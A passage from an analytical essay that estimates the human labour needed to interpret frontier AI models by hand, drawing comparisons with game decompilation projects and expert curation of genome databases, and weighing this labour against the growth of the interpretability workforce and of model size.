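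Comparing projects also doesn't settle whether effort rose in proportion to program size. Majora's Mask took the Zelda group more than twice as long as Ocarina of Time, but the dates don't show whether that was because it had more code, harder code or fewer active volunteers. GoldenEye 007 took dozens of people more than nine years, according to Time Extension's *After 9 Years Of Work GoldenEye 007 N64 Is Now 100% Decompiled* (2026), although AI agents could have helped near the end. But one coder, Ryan Dwyer, had matched 97 percent of Perfect Dark, a game for the same console, by October 2022.

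### What repeated code saves

ReC98's instruction counts show how much work existing knowledge can save. The games contain two libraries, collections of ready-made code, for which the developer found the source. An early count that included the libraries has 342,691 instructions across the second to fifth games. The instructions remaining and percentages completed in a later count imply that only about 154,000 of these needed work, so recognising the libraries removed more than half the job.

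This reduces the labour but does not necessarily lower the exponent *b*. The same counts imply that each of the four games contains 44,000 to 49,000 instructions of library code, with no clear trend. The remaining code, which needed human work, grew by 22 percent from the second game to the fifth, from about 34,000 instructions to 42,000, while total size grew by 10 percent. A library of fixed size saves a smaller share of the work in a larger program, so labour rises faster than size. Repetition lowers *b* only if larger programs contain a larger share of repeated code.

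The saving in effort is more reliable across a series of programs. When the same function appears in several of the games, the ReC98 developer's work on it counts for all of them. These gains become rarer as the unexamined shared code runs out. For networks, the equivalent would be features that carry over from one model to its successor.

Entangled code is a greater obstacle to reverse engineering than size alone. freshollie (2022) reported in *Sonic Advance 2 decompilation* that, with about 80 percent of the game decompiled, the number of functions that didn't match was increasing because the team had reached more complex parts of the game. Most of the remaining code was for boss fights. The largest boss fight in the ReC98 games is also a huge piece of code, but ReC98 reported that a single delivery on it covered 2.47 percent of the code in all five games, compared with 6 percent in the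 whole of 2021.

### The last few percent

Most projects with intermediate figures slowed towards the end. VGC's *Zelda 64 decomp project nears completion, increasing chance of PC port* reported that the Zelda group had decompiled 91 percent of Ocarina of Time after a little over 18 months. That is about 5 percentage points a month. The remaining 9 points took about three months, or 3 a month. Work on Majora's Mask slowed more. The group had reached 94 percent by May 2024, after 38 months, and needed another seven months for the last 6 points, so its pace fell from 2.5 points a month to 0.9.

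The decompilation of Perfect Dark went from 97 percent matched in October 2022 to just over 99 percent in November 2023, according to Hackaday's *Perfect Dark* (2023). But Time Extension's *N64 Classic Perfect Dark Decompiled* (2022) quotes Dwyer as saying that the unmatched functions already did the same thing as the originals. The remaining work was to get the compiler to reproduce the original machine code, as in the last stage of the Decomperson contest, so the slow finish is weak evidence of how hard the code was to understand. AI agents have since become good at matching such functions, as Chris Lewis found with the last ten in another project.

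Sonic Advance 2 was hard to decompile at least partly because of the code itself. freshollie expected to match everything by the summer, but in October 2024 the team had decompiled 99.2 percent of the game and matched perhaps 95 percent.

A slow finish doesn't by itself mean that *b* is above 1. If every program has the same share of hard functions, a program twice as large has twice as many of them. The exponent rises only if larger programs have a larger share of hard functions, and nobody has published figures on that. But slow finishes make forecasts from early progress too optimistic, because people tend to leave the hardest functions until last.

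Work remains after a complete match. The Ocarina of Time group still had to rename and reorganise code and write documentation. GamesRadar+'s *After 3 years, these Legend of Zelda fans have finally finished decompiling* reported that after Majora's Mask reached 100 percent, a member of the group told followers there was "still tons of work to be done", including fixing fake matches. A fake match is code that compiles to the right bytes but that the original programmer is unlikely to have written. The ReC98 developer says that the time spent on decompilation "almost pales" beside research and documentation, which included identifying 78 bugs in the first game alone.

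Many attempts never got that far. GalaxyHaxz wrote that earlier modders had reverse engineered much or all of Diablo, usually alone, then moved on because it took too much time or they lost interest. They rarely published their code, so the next person had to start again. One person who hoped to contribute to the Sonic Advance 2 project was slowly learning assembly when other commitments got in the way. The publisher Take-Two made a copyright claim against a project to decompile two Grand Theft Auto games, and the dispute was settled. Lists of completed games leave out such cases, so they make full reconstruction look more achievable than it was.

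### Answering one question takes much less work

Most professional reverse engineers look for specific facts about a program, such as whether it contains a particular flaw or what a piece of malware sends and where, and never try to explain the whole program. Votipka and colleagues cite an experiment in which people took 39 minutes on average to answer common questions about malware from decompiled snippets of under 150 lines. The 16 participants in their own study had spent between several hours and several weeks on real programs.

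They could finish so soon because they read selectively. In the larger RE-Mind program, experts spent about 45 seconds per block on the functions they needed and 11 seconds on those they didn't. Overall, they took 57 minutes for 207 lines. At that rate, a program of a million lines would take 4,600 hours, or 2.6 person-years, even if *b* is exactly 1. A reverse engineer who can answer a question about such a program in a few weeks must have left most of it unread. Labour for this kind of work depends mainly on the amount of code relevant to the question, and that amount can grow much more slowly than the program.

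The approach needs a starting point. Several experts in RE-Mind found the instruction that prints the success message and worked backwards from it. Someone who wants to show that a program contains no hidden harmful function has no such starting point and has to account for the code that other analysts would skip.

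## Where did expert curation of genomes fall behind?

A genome, like a binary, comes with no explanation. Sequencing machines read the order of its DNA letters, and biologists then work out which stretches are genes and what those genes do, a process called annotation. Most annotation concerns genes that carry the instructions for proteins, the molecules that carry out most of a cell's functions. Public databases have employed specialists to annotate proteins since the 1980s, and these databases publish counts of how many proteins are finished.

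### Finding genes and recording their functions

Software finds most genes, and people correct its predictions. *Diaci v3.0* (2024) describes how annotators did this for the Asian citrus psyllid, an insect that spreads a citrus disease. They used an editor to compare the predicted genes with other evidence, such as RNA (the copies that cells make of active genes) and proteins from related insects. They corrected genes by hand and removed 258 predictions, including duplicates that don't exist in the insect and genes with no supporting RNA. The final gene set combines their corrections with the software's predictions for the remaining genes.

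Recording what a gene does requires an experiment and then curation, in which someone reads the experiment and enters the result in a database. The best-known curated collection of proteins is Swiss-Prot, the expert-reviewed part of the public database UniProt. Software annotates the other part, TrEMBL.

A UniProt curator usually starts with a protein, searches for papers about it, skims the abstracts and reads the promising papers in full. In *On expert curation and scalability*, Poux, Arighi and colleagues (2017) had five curators log every paper they assessed over six months. Of 4,680 papers, 814 (17 percent) contained something worth adding. Another 584 were already in the database. The rest were off topic, low priority, repetitive, weakly supported, or of a kind that curators handle separately or avoid, such as reviews. For the enzyme CYP4F2, curators used 15 of 285 papers, according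 to *The UniProtKB guide to the human proteome*.

One paper can lead to changes in many entries. A 2016 paper reported the structure of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*' mitochondrial calcium uniporter, a channel that lets calcium into the cell's energy-producing compartments, along with experiments on the human version. UniProt's curators read it with other recent articles and updated the entries for the channel in worms, humans, mice and a slime mould, and then the entries for the proteins that regulate it. By comparing the species, they settled a conflict about how one of the human regulators sits in the membrane.

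Curators also have to revisit old decisions. They once left out a report linking variants of the human gene DENND1B to asthma because they thought the evidence was too weak. In 2016, after other groups published new results, they added it.

A rough estimate from the log is that each newly added paper took 5.5 hours of curators' time, including the time spent rejecting others. This assumes the five curators spent all their working time on this task, about 900 hours each. They presumably had other duties, so the true figure is probably lower.

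The best figures for whole genomes come from BioCyc, a collection of databases that mostly cover bacteria and other microbes. Caspi, Wilson-Mortier and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of the impact of manual curation in BioCyc*, report that curating one bacterial genome takes between two weeks and three person-months. The three-month example, the lactic acid bacterium *Lactiplantibacillus plantarum*, has 3,014 protein-coding genes, so curation took about nine minutes per gene. Shah's guess for InceptionV1 implies 1.8 hours per neuron. But Olah's team had to do its own experiments, while BioCyc's curators were reading about other people's and could pass quickly over genes that nobody had studied.

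### A forecast borrowed from software testing

In 2007, William Baumgartner and colleagues used a tool from software engineering, the found/fixed graph, to estimate whether curators would ever finish. The graph plots two running totals over time, the bugs testers have found and the bugs programmers have fixed. The gap between the lines is the number of bugs still open. As a program nears completion, testers find fewer new bugs, so the first line flattens and the second catches up. If the gap stays the same or widens, the program won't be finished at the current rate of work.

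In *Manual curation is not sufficient for annotation of genomic databases*, Baumgartner and colleagues treated each missing annotation as a software bug. The bug is found when a gene or protein enters the database without the annotation, and fixed when somebody supplies it. They applied this method to two large public databases, Swiss-Prot and Entrez Gene, and projected the trends forward. They concluded that manual curation would take far too long to finish annotating even the most important model organisms, the species that laboratories study most. At the rates of the time, it would never finish annotating the proteins of every sequenced species.

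The part of the forecast about all species looked right ten years later. *eGenPub, a text mining system for extending computationally mapped bibliography* reports that UniProt held over 85 million protein sequences in May 2017. Swiss-Prot's curators had reviewed just over 550,000 of them, or about 0.65 percent, according to *Bioinformatics on a national scale* (2017). Swiss-Prot was first released in 1986, so it had grown by about 18,000 entries a year. At that pace, reviewing the rest of the 2017 backlog would take about 4,800 years, even if no new sequences were added.

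Few people did this work. *Bioinformatics on a national scale* puts Swiss-Prot's group in Switzerland at about 40 people, who worked with other curators in Britain and the United States. It is unclear whether the figure covers only curators or the whole staff, more than 60 percent of whom were curators. BioCyc had a similar shortfall. In 2014, curators gave moderate or intensive attention to only 42 of its more than 3,500 single-organism databases, according to *A computational platform to maintain and migrate manual functional annotations*.

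The forecast has been less accurate for model organisms. By 2017 Swiss-Prot had an entry for every human protein-coding gene, and its curators had processed more than half of the relevant papers on human proteins. They described their coverage of human proteins as comprehensive and up to date, but still considered their work incomplete for *C. elegans*, the fruit fly and thale cress (the standard laboratory plant). Separate databases for those species filled some of the gaps.

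The method is also flawed because it counts every unannotated gene as unfinished work for a curator, even though more curators could not annotate genes on which nobody has done an experiment.

### The curators' reply

UniProt's curators have argued that raw paper counts overstate their task. They add 8,000 to 10,000 papers a year, while PubMed, the main index of biomedical research, grows by over a million. To estimate how many of those papers UniProt needs, Poux and colleagues took a random sample of 500 PubMed articles from 2013 to 2015. Two curators sorted them independently and agreed more than 99 percent of the time. Ninety percent of the articles had nothing to do with UniProt's work. Nineteen articles contained information worth recording, and only ten of those would have added something essential to existing entries.

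From this, Poux and colleagues estimated that at most 2 to 3 percent of PubMed, or 20,000 to 25,000 articles a year, is worth curating, and that UniProt covers 35 to 45 percent of those articles. They concluded that expert curation is scalable, and that a reasonable increase in funding would let them cover the vast majority of relevant papers. By their estimates, that would require UniProt to curate two to three times as many papers as it does.

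The estimate relies on just ten papers from a sample of 500, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 3.6 percent. UniProt's yearly output could therefore cover anywhere from a quarter of the relevant papers to nearly all of them. The curators' log provides a second estimate, since 42 percent of the relevant papers in it were already in the database. But the curators chose which proteins to work on, so those papers are not a random sample.

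Still, the basic point is a good one, and it applies to other databases. *From prior knowledge to data-informed models* (2026) cites an estimate that Pathway Commons, which collects data on how molecules interact, covers about 1 to 3 percent of the biomedical literature. Most of that literature isn't about molecular interactions, though, so the figure is weak evidence of how much relevant work the database has missed.

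The claim about scaling is weaker. If the literature doubles, two percent of it is also twice as many papers. As with repeated code in software, selection lowers *b* only if the share that people can skip keeps growing. A report from PomBase, the database for fission yeast, is better evidence for Poux and colleagues' claim. The number of papers on that yeast had stayed stable over the years, and PomBase's staff considered curating them sustainable. The number of papers about one species probably depends on how many laboratories study it, not on how much DNA the world has sequenced.

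Selection also leaves out some usable knowledge. UniProt concentrates on widely studied species, and Poux and colleagues acknowledge that it lacks the resources to curate species with smaller research communities. Laboratories have done experiments on some of these species, but no curator has recorded the results. *A crowdsourcing open platform for literature curation in UniProt* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes a system through which UniProt has asked researchers to help by submitting papers.

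### What curation costs

Curation is cheap compared with the research it records. Peter Karp, who runs the *E. coli* database EcoCyc and co-wrote the BioCyc study, put the cost of curating one article at roughly a tenth of what a journal charges to publish it open access. He gave the figure in *Can we replace curation with information extraction software?* (Karp, 2016), a response to a proposal that databases save money by having software read the papers.

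Karp argued that the software made too many mistakes, even in the first step of recognising names in a text. Six leading programs for recognising the names of such things as genes, diseases and chemicals had error rates from 6 to 46 percent, averaging 18. (The error rate is one minus the F-score, which combines the share of a program's answers that are right with the share of right answers it finds.) In a competition to recognise the names of chemicals and diseases, 16 teams averaged 24 percent. Existing programs also extracted only one narrow kind of fact, such as which two proteins interact, whereas EcoCyc's curators read many papers on a protein, decide between conflicting results and write a summary that can run to several paragraphs.

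Karp saw more promise in software that assists curators. One program, built for the *C. elegans* database WormBase, finds sentences that seem to state where in the cell a protein is located and fills in a form for a curator to approve or correct. In a test with two other databases, it made curators 2.5 times as efficient at one and 10 times at the other, even though its F-scores were only 0.51 and 0.55.

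Gains like these apply to only one part of the job. If curators spend a tenth of their time recording locations, doing that part ten times faster saves 9 percent of their labour. Karp complained that nobody had weighed such savings against the cost of building and maintaining the tools.

Karp wrote six years before ChatGPT and expected no quick solution to a problem that AI researchers had failed to solve in 60 years. The error rates therefore don't show how well current language models would do the same job. Some practical issues remain, such as whether a tool speeds up the whole job and who settles conflicts between papers.

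### Copied annotations

For proteins that curators never reach, UniProt copies annotations from similar proteins. Software groups closely related, well-annotated proteins from Swiss-Prot, identifies the annotations they all share and transfers these to similar proteins in TrEMBL, as *Shared resources, shared costs* explains. In the labour equation, machines handle over 99 percent of the parts (*a*), and people spend almost no time checking each result (*c*). A few hours of reading can therefore provide annotations for a great many proteins.

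Proteins with similar sequences can do different things. Enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions, belong to superfamilies whose members share an ancestor and some features of their chemistry. Within a superfamily, each family carries out its own reaction. A program that recognises an enzyme's superfamily may still copy its reaction from the wrong family.

Schnoes, Brown and colleagues (2009), in *Annotation Error in Public Databases*, measured how often databases misannotate enzymes. They chose 37 enzyme families that biochemists had studied in detail, from six superfamilies, and collected 7,255 sequences that four databases assigned to them. They counted a sequence as misannotated if it failed any of four tests. To pass, it had to match the known patterns of the superfamily and then those of the family, contain the amino acids that the reaction requires, and score above a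 cutoff on a statistical model of the family.

The table gives the average percentage of misannotated sequences for three of the superfamilies. Annotations in GenBank NR, TrEMBL and KEGG (a database of metabolic pathways) rely mainly on software.

| Superfamily | GenBank NR | TrEMBL | KEGG | Swiss-Prot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enolase | 24 | 22 | 22 | About 0 |
| Crotonase | 12 | 32 | 46 | About 0 |
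| Terpene cyclase | 5 | 8 | 3 | 4 |

The worst superfamily averaged more than 60 percent wrong annotations in the automated databases. Error rates varied even more among individual families. In GenBank NR, they ranged from zero for one family in the enolase superfamily to 90 percent for another. Swiss-Prot was much more accurate overall, but a few families had high error rates there too.

The results held up well when Schnoes and colleagues checked them. They searched the literature for experiments on 1,155 sequences they had marked as wrong and found only six that contradicted that judgement. Biochemists later characterised 27 of the sequences in the study, and the study's tests had classified 26 of them correctly. Looser cutoffs lowered the error rates somewhat, but most of the errors remained. But the study covered only superfamilies in which related enzymes carry out different reactions,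 where copying is most likely to fail, so the error rates for proteins in general could be much lower.

About 85 percent of the errors in GenBank NR were overpredictions, meaning annotations more specific than the evidence justified. Often the software assigned a protein to the correct superfamily but also gave it a specific function without enough evidence. Feature labels for neural networks could go wrong in the same way, for example if a feature is labeled "Python code that reads files" but responds to code of any kind.

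Better methods and more data did not solve the problem during the period studied. Almost none of the sequences submitted to GenBank NR for these families in 1993 were misannotated, but about 40 percent of those submitted in 2005 were. Schnoes and colleagues found signs that errors were spreading from older entries to new ones. When they rechecked a sample of 111 sequences they had found to be wrong, 96 percent still had the same annotation, and only three had been corrected.

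One such error concerned an enzyme that breaks down ureidoglycolate and releases urea. Nearly every database described it as a different enzyme that releases ammonia, and the mistake spread to research projects. According to Caspi and colleagues, only MetaCyc, a curated database in the BioCyc collection, listed the correct function.

Curators can stop an error before it spreads. Early reports said the protein METTL14 could attach small chemical tags called methyl groups. Later work cast doubt on this, so UniProt's curators corrected the entry and added a warning. *UniProt* explains that the correction keeps software from copying the doubtful function to METTL14's counterparts in other species. An expert's time is more useful on an entry that thousands of others depend on, and researchers who reuse explanations between AI models would have the same reason to check the originals carefully.

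Experts can also direct the copying. The Gene Ontology Consortium, which maintains a standard vocabulary for gene functions, has built a reviewed set of functions for human genes by modelling how gene families evolved. *A compendium of human gene functions derived from evolutionary modelling* (2025) draws on findings from more than 175,000 publications, many of them about related genes in other species. *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026* announces a second version of the set.

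### How much do curators still correct?

Caspi and colleagues measured what curators added to ten bacterial genomes that software had already annotated. They compared protein names before and after curation and found that curators had changed 6,753 of 26,126, or about 26 percent. They then reviewed 1,907 of these changes to separate those that altered the stated function from those that only reworded the name. They estimated that curators had changed the stated function of an average of 13 percent of the proteins in each genome, ranging from about 5 to 23 percent.

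Some of these changes assigned a function where none was listed, and some corrected a wrong one. In *L. plantarum*, a protein listed as importing a different sugar turned out to import sucrose. Other changes made a vague label specific, such as relabeling an "MFS transporter" as a nicotinamide transporter. Curators also made labels less specific when the evidence did not support the detail. They changed the reactions listed for nearly half of the enzymes and added or removed an average of 90 metabolic pathways per genome.

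Caspi and colleagues calculate that a researcher who picks ten genes from an uncurated genome has a 77 percent chance of including at least one with the wrong function. This assumes that 13.5 percent of genes are wrong, which leaves a 23 percent chance (0.865 to the power 10) that all ten are right. Counting every improvement as the correction of an error inflates the estimate, because some of the original labels were vague rather than wrong. But the estimate also leaves out errors in genes that nobody has studied, which lowers it, because curators had no papers with which to detect them. The team, which includes BioCyc's own staff, says it measured how often curators changed functions, not how much more accurate the databases became. Curators make mistakes too, though an earlier study the team cites put their error rate at only about 1.5 percent.

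Across the ten genomes, which range from 889 to 3,636 genes, fitting the total number of changes against the number of genes gives an exponent *b* of about 1.2. Leaving out the smallest genome, *Chlamydia trachomatis*, lowers it to 0.6, so these data don't show whether the work grows faster or more slowly than the genome. *Helicobacter pylori* needed 982 changes, almost as many as the 1,102 for *Enterococcus faecalis*, which has more than twice as many genes. Caspi and colleagues say that the time a genome takes depends on how much people have published about it and how good the existing annotation is. Either can easily outweigh a twofold difference in size.

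### Genes that nobody has studied

Scientists have sequenced more than 100,000 bacterial genomes. At two weeks to three months per genome, curating 100,000 would take between 3,800 and 25,000 person-years. Hiring enough curators to do this would achieve little, because most of these bacteria have few published experiments for curators to read. Schnoes and colleagues noted in 2009 that biologists had tested only a tiny fraction of known proteins, and that even their fastest methods could handle at most a few thousand at a time.

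Gaps in knowledge remain even for *Escherichia coli*, the bacterium that biologists know best. *About the dark corners in the gene function space of Escherichia coli* tracks how many genes of the standard laboratory strain the scientific literature has mentioned since 1939. The number grew for decades, then apparently levelled off after 2019. As the title suggests, some genes have received no attention at all. Curators who read every paper on *E. coli* would therefore still be unable to explain parts of its genome.

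Small genomes have this problem too. In 2016, researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute built a bacterium with only 473 genes by removing nearly every gene it could do without. They did not know what 149 of the remaining genes did, even though most of them were necessary for the cell to live or grow at a useful rate. Curators could not record these genes' functions because nobody had discovered them yet.

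The shortage of curators matters most where laboratories have published results that no database has recorded, as with the less popular species that UniProt passes over. For the great majority of sequences, no one has done the experiments. Neural networks are easier to experiment on, because a researcher can switch off a component, see the effect within seconds, repeat the test on thousands of inputs and undo the change afterwards. If interpretability falls behind, the cause is more likely to be a lack of people to choose experiments and interpret the results than a lack of experiments.

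## How many people would it take to interpret a frontier model by hand?

If people explain every part of a model themselves, *a* is zero and the labour equation reduces to *H* = *N* × *h*, the number of parts times the hours each one takes. Nobody has done this for a frontier model, so *H* has to be estimated. Each input to the estimate can be measured (counted or known directly), inferred from other measurements, or assumed. The number of parameters is the only input anyone has measured for frontier models, and many developers keep even that secret.

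### The size of frontier models

The Chinese company Moonshot AI does publish the size of Kimi K3, which it released in July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the blog for the company's Kimi models.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates the sizes of closed models from how many obscure facts they know. A model can't work out the year a small museum opened by reasoning, so it has to store it, and earlier research suggests that each parameter can hold two to four bits of such knowledge. Li tested 93 open models of known size and found that a tenfold increase in parameters raised the score by about 16 percentage points. Using that relationship to estimate size from score gives about 4.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5 and 3.5 trillion for Claude Fable 5, though either figure could be too high or too low by a factor of three. The method also underestimates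 the size of models that often decline to answer, such as Claude Opus 4.8, which it puts at only 236 billion parameters.

K3's published size is close enough to these estimates to stand in for a frontier model.

### Choosing the part to count

The labour for a model of K3's size depends heavily on which part people set out to explain.

| Part | Number | Time for each | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
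| Parameter | 2.8 trillion (measured) | 1 second (assumed) | 430,000 |
| Neuron | 140 million (assumed) | 10 minutes (assumed) | 13,000 |
| Feature | 10 million (assumed) | 10 minutes (assumed) | 930 |
| Circuit | 100,000 (assumed) | 12 hours (inferred) | 670 |

A single parameter means almost nothing on its own, so the first row shows only how much there is to read. The second row assumes about 20,000 parameters per neuron, which is plausible for a very wide network. One advantage of neurons over features is that the model's design fixes their number, so two analysts will agree on it. Most researchers trace circuits through feature dictionaries or larger components because they believe neurons are uninterpretable. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) challenges that belief with the finding that a circuit involves relatively few neurons. This makes it easier to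 explain one behaviour neuron by neuron, but does not reduce the number of neurons in the model.

The estimate of 12 hours per circuit comes from Anthropic's circuit tracing and includes failed attempts. The number of circuits is arbitrary. At that rate, interpreting a million circuits would take 6,700 person-years. Explaining each circuit as generally as the Chinchilla study attempted to would take far longer.

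K3 complicates the choice because its mixture-of-experts design sends each token through only 16 of its 896 experts, which are blocks of neurons. Somebody explaining a single answer can ignore most of the model, but explaining the whole model means covering every expert, since other inputs will use the rest. Li's results support counting all the experts. Among mixture-of-experts models, total parameters accounted for 67 percent of the variation in factual knowledge, compared with 41 percent for the parameters active on each token.

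Those results are also relevant to the scaling exponent *b*. Li compared 100 open models released between 2023 and 2026 and found no detectable improvement over time in how much a model of a given size knows, although reasoning ability per parameter has risen quickly. Each fact seems to take up a fixed amount of space, so a complete inventory of what a model knows would have an exponent of about 1. The exponent for procedures might be lower, since a person who understands how a model looks up founding years doesn't have to read every year it has stored.

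### Ten million features at ten minutes each

Feature labels are the most practical unit for an estimate because researchers already produce them in large numbers. Labeling ten million features at ten minutes each would take 1.67 million hours, or about 930 person-years.

The count of ten million depends more on the dictionary than on the model. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 features at three points in every layer of Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Across the model's 28 layers, the smaller dictionaries yield 1.4 million features and the larger ones 5.5 million. At ten minutes per feature, interpreting this small model would take 127 person-years with the smaller dictionaries and 510 with the larger ones.

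Labelling every feature in the larger dictionaries would take four times as long and might not help people understand the model any better. When He and colleagues replaced the outputs of attention layers with the dictionaries' reconstructions, the larger dictionaries preserved the model's performance less reliably than the smaller ones. They suggest that a larger dictionary splits stable features into narrower, less consistent fragments.

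K3 is about 1,650 times as large as Qwen3-1.7B. If the number of features grows in proportion to size, the 1.4 million features become 2.3 billion. If it grows with the square root of size, they become 56 million. Both figures are probably too high, because neighbouring layers are likely to repeat many features. Scaling up a single layer's dictionary of 16,000 features in proportion to size gives 27 million. Anthropic used up to 30 million features to trace circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Ten million is therefore a low estimate for a frontier model, though nobody knows the true number.

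| Number of features | 1 minute each | 10 minutes each | 1.8 hours each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 million | 13 person-years | 127 | 1,400 |
| 10 million | 93 | 930 | 10,000 |
| 30 million | 280 | 2,800 | 30,000 |
| 2.3 billion | 21,000 | 210,000 | 2.3 million |

One minute is enough to skim a few examples and type a phrase. Ten minutes is close to the nine minutes that BioCyc's curators spend on an average gene, and Shah's guess about InceptionV1 implies 1.8 hours per neuron. That longer time includes inventing methods, so it is probably too high for routine labelling. But ten minutes leaves little time to test whether a feature affects what the model does next.

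### Adding the links between features

Labelling features doesn't show how they affect one another. Ten million features form about 50 trillion pairs, and spending one second on each pair would take 7.7 million person-years. This labour grows with the square of the number of features, so *b* is 2 for pairs if the number of features grows in proportion to model size. Even if the number of features grows only as model size to the power 0.75, *b* is 1.5.

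In most pairs, the features don't influence each other enough to need explaining, and software can discard those pairs. If each feature has 20 links that matter and each link takes a minute to explain, the links add 1,850 person-years, which triples the total to about 2,800. Labour still grows in proportion to the number of features, as long as 20 links per feature are enough.

Anthropic's pruned graphs have something like 100 links per feature, and each graph covers only one prompt. At 100 links per feature, interpreting the links alone by hand would take 9,300 person-years.

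Weak evidence also suggests that circuits get bigger in larger models. In the human analyses that Haklay and colleagues collected, the LLaMA-7B circuit is about five times as large as a typical one in GPT-2 small, which implies that circuits grow roughly as model size to the power 0.4. If the number of circuits also rises in proportion to model size, *b* for the whole job is about 1.4. This figure could easily be wrong because the circuits perform different tasks. Still, labour could grow faster than model size in this way even if people never spend time on an irrelevant pair.

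### How many people are available?

The best available headcount comes from a public tally of AI safety organisations in September 2025. Its compiler estimated staff numbers from the organisations' websites. The ten organisations that specialise in interpretability have the equivalent of 122 full-time staff, including 40 at Anthropic and 29 at the start-up Goodfire. This count excludes interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which the tally lists under other topics, and most of those at universities.

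A survey of papers at three leading machine learning conferences suggests how many people the tally misses. A language model sorted nearly 56,000 accepted papers by title and abstract, and classified 657 as interpretability for AI safety, the largest safety topic. Only 150 of 954 safety papers from 2026 had a link to a known safety organisation or funder. If the same ratio held for people in interpretability, 122 staff would imply a field of almost 800 people. That is probably too high, since authors outside these organisations often spend only part of their time on interpretability.

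If everyone in the field stopped their research and labelled features, 122 people would finish the base case in 7.6 years and 800 would finish it in 14 months. Developers replace models much faster than that. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and had reached its fifth successor, GPT-5.5, by April 2026. Moonshot AI was offering Kimi K2.6 in April 2026 and announced K3 in July. Training no longer takes long either. Mistral trained its trillion-parameter model from scratch in roughly two months, according to *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026).

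Labelling ten million features in three months would take 3,700 people. The existing field could label between 3 and 22 percent of them in that time. Expanding the field thirtyfold would be difficult, partly because AI safety organisations already have too few senior researchers to supervise newcomers. But labelling requires less supervision than original research, so the shortage may matter less.

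### Is the workforce growing fast enough?

Barez and colleagues describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it, and warn that it may widen as models scale. To keep pace, labour and productivity together have to double at least *b* times for every doubling in model size; otherwise the gap widens.

Based on an exponential curve fitted to the tally, the number of technical AI safety staff grows by 21 percent, or 0.28 doublings, a year. The tally covers every safety topic, so using this rate for interpretability assumes that interpretability staff grows equally fast.

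Growth in model size is harder to estimate because frontier models shrank for a while. According to *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, GPT-4o had around 200 billion parameters and Claude 3.5 Sonnet around 400 billion, roughly a tenth as many as GPT-4. BizTechReports' *Frontier AI model growth slows as “small” models scale up* (2026) cites a very low estimate from the research firm Omdia, that frontier models had grown by only about 5 percent a year since 2021, after growing more than a hundredfold in the previous two years.

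Li's test compares models on a single scale. GPT-5.5 scored 14 percentage points higher than GPT-4, which implies that it is seven to eight times as large. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so frontier models have doubled in size about once a year since then. Epoch AI's figures imply that GPT-4 was larger, with around 2 trillion parameters, in which case model size would have doubled only a little more than once over the whole period. GPT-5.5 is 23 times as large as GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024, less than two years earlier. That is about fivefold growth a year, but GPT-4o was unusually small, so part of the increase is a return to earlier sizes.

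The table shows the factor by which people would have to increase their productivity every year, given a workforce that grows by 21 percent.

| Growth in model size (inferred) | *b* = 0.5 | *b* = 1 | *b* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent a year | No increase | No increase | No increase |
| Doubling every year | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Fivefold every year | 1.9 | 4.3 | 9.8 |

At Omdia's rate, the workforce slowly catches up with the models whatever the exponent. With *b* = 1, a field that can label 3 percent of a model's features today would need about 24 years to reach full coverage, and one that can label 22 percent would need about 11 years.

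If models double in size every year, productivity would have to rise over five years by about twofold with an exponent of *b* = 0.5, 12-fold with *b* = 1 and 70-fold with *b* = 1.5. A 12-fold rise means explaining a feature in 50 seconds instead of ten minutes. Better software for viewing features might achieve part of that, but a person still has to read the examples and think about them.

The workforce could be growing faster than the tally indicates. The conference survey found 370 safety papers in 2024 and 744 in 2025. If the workforce doubled every year, it would keep pace with yearly doublings in model size at *b* = 1, with no gain in productivity. But the conferences accepted 38 percent more papers overall in 2025, and the number of safety papers could also have increased because each person wrote more.

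Halving the time between releases cancels out a doubling of the workforce. The number of models is also growing. Epoch AI projects that there will be around 30 notable models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. That is an average of 57 new models a year, and labelling ten million features in each would occupy 53,000 people full-time. Some of these models will be smaller than K3, and not all of them will need a separate explanation.

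One participant in an online debate about interpretability argued that human labour should grow more slowly than any power of network size, for example logarithmically. Each doubling in size would then add a fixed number of hours. People who explain every part by hand could achieve this only if they had already explained most of the parts in an earlier model.

### What carries over to the next model?

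The strongest evidence for reuse comes from *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026), which trained one feature dictionary for four language models from different families, each with about a billion parameters. Each model has its own encoder, which converts its activations into scores for the shared features, and its own decoder, which converts the scores back into activations. During training, all four models process the same text, and the method adds up their scores for each feature and keeps only the features with the highest totals. Each model's decoder must then reconstruct its activations from those features, using either that model's scores or another's. Half the time, the method selects features using only one randomly chosen model's scores, so that the dictionary also works when only one model is available.

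The shared dictionary explained 80 percent of the variation in the models' activations, compared with 83 percent for dictionaries trained separately. Ognev and colleagues then wrote one label for each shared feature. Among labels that passed a clarity test, the shared ones fitted the individual models about as well as labels written for separate dictionaries. They could also add a new model by training only its encoder and decoder, which left the features and their labels unchanged.

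This is encouraging, but the training rewards the four models for agreeing, and they are all small. A frontier model may have features that no billion-parameter model has. A fixed dictionary has no entries for these features, so they would be part of the unexplained remainder, where nobody would look for them.

Separately trained dictionaries carry over much less well. Ognev and colleagues cite earlier findings that two dictionaries disagree on most features even when they differ only in the random numbers used to start training. *The Story So Far* similarly describes different teams reporting different results from the same model. A feature that researchers had labelled "God" might, on closer inspection, respond to any awe-inspiring text. Because these disagreements arise within one model, they are better evidence about the dictionaries than about whether models resemble each other. A team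 that wants to reuse its labels should therefore keep its dictionary fixed and fit new models to it.

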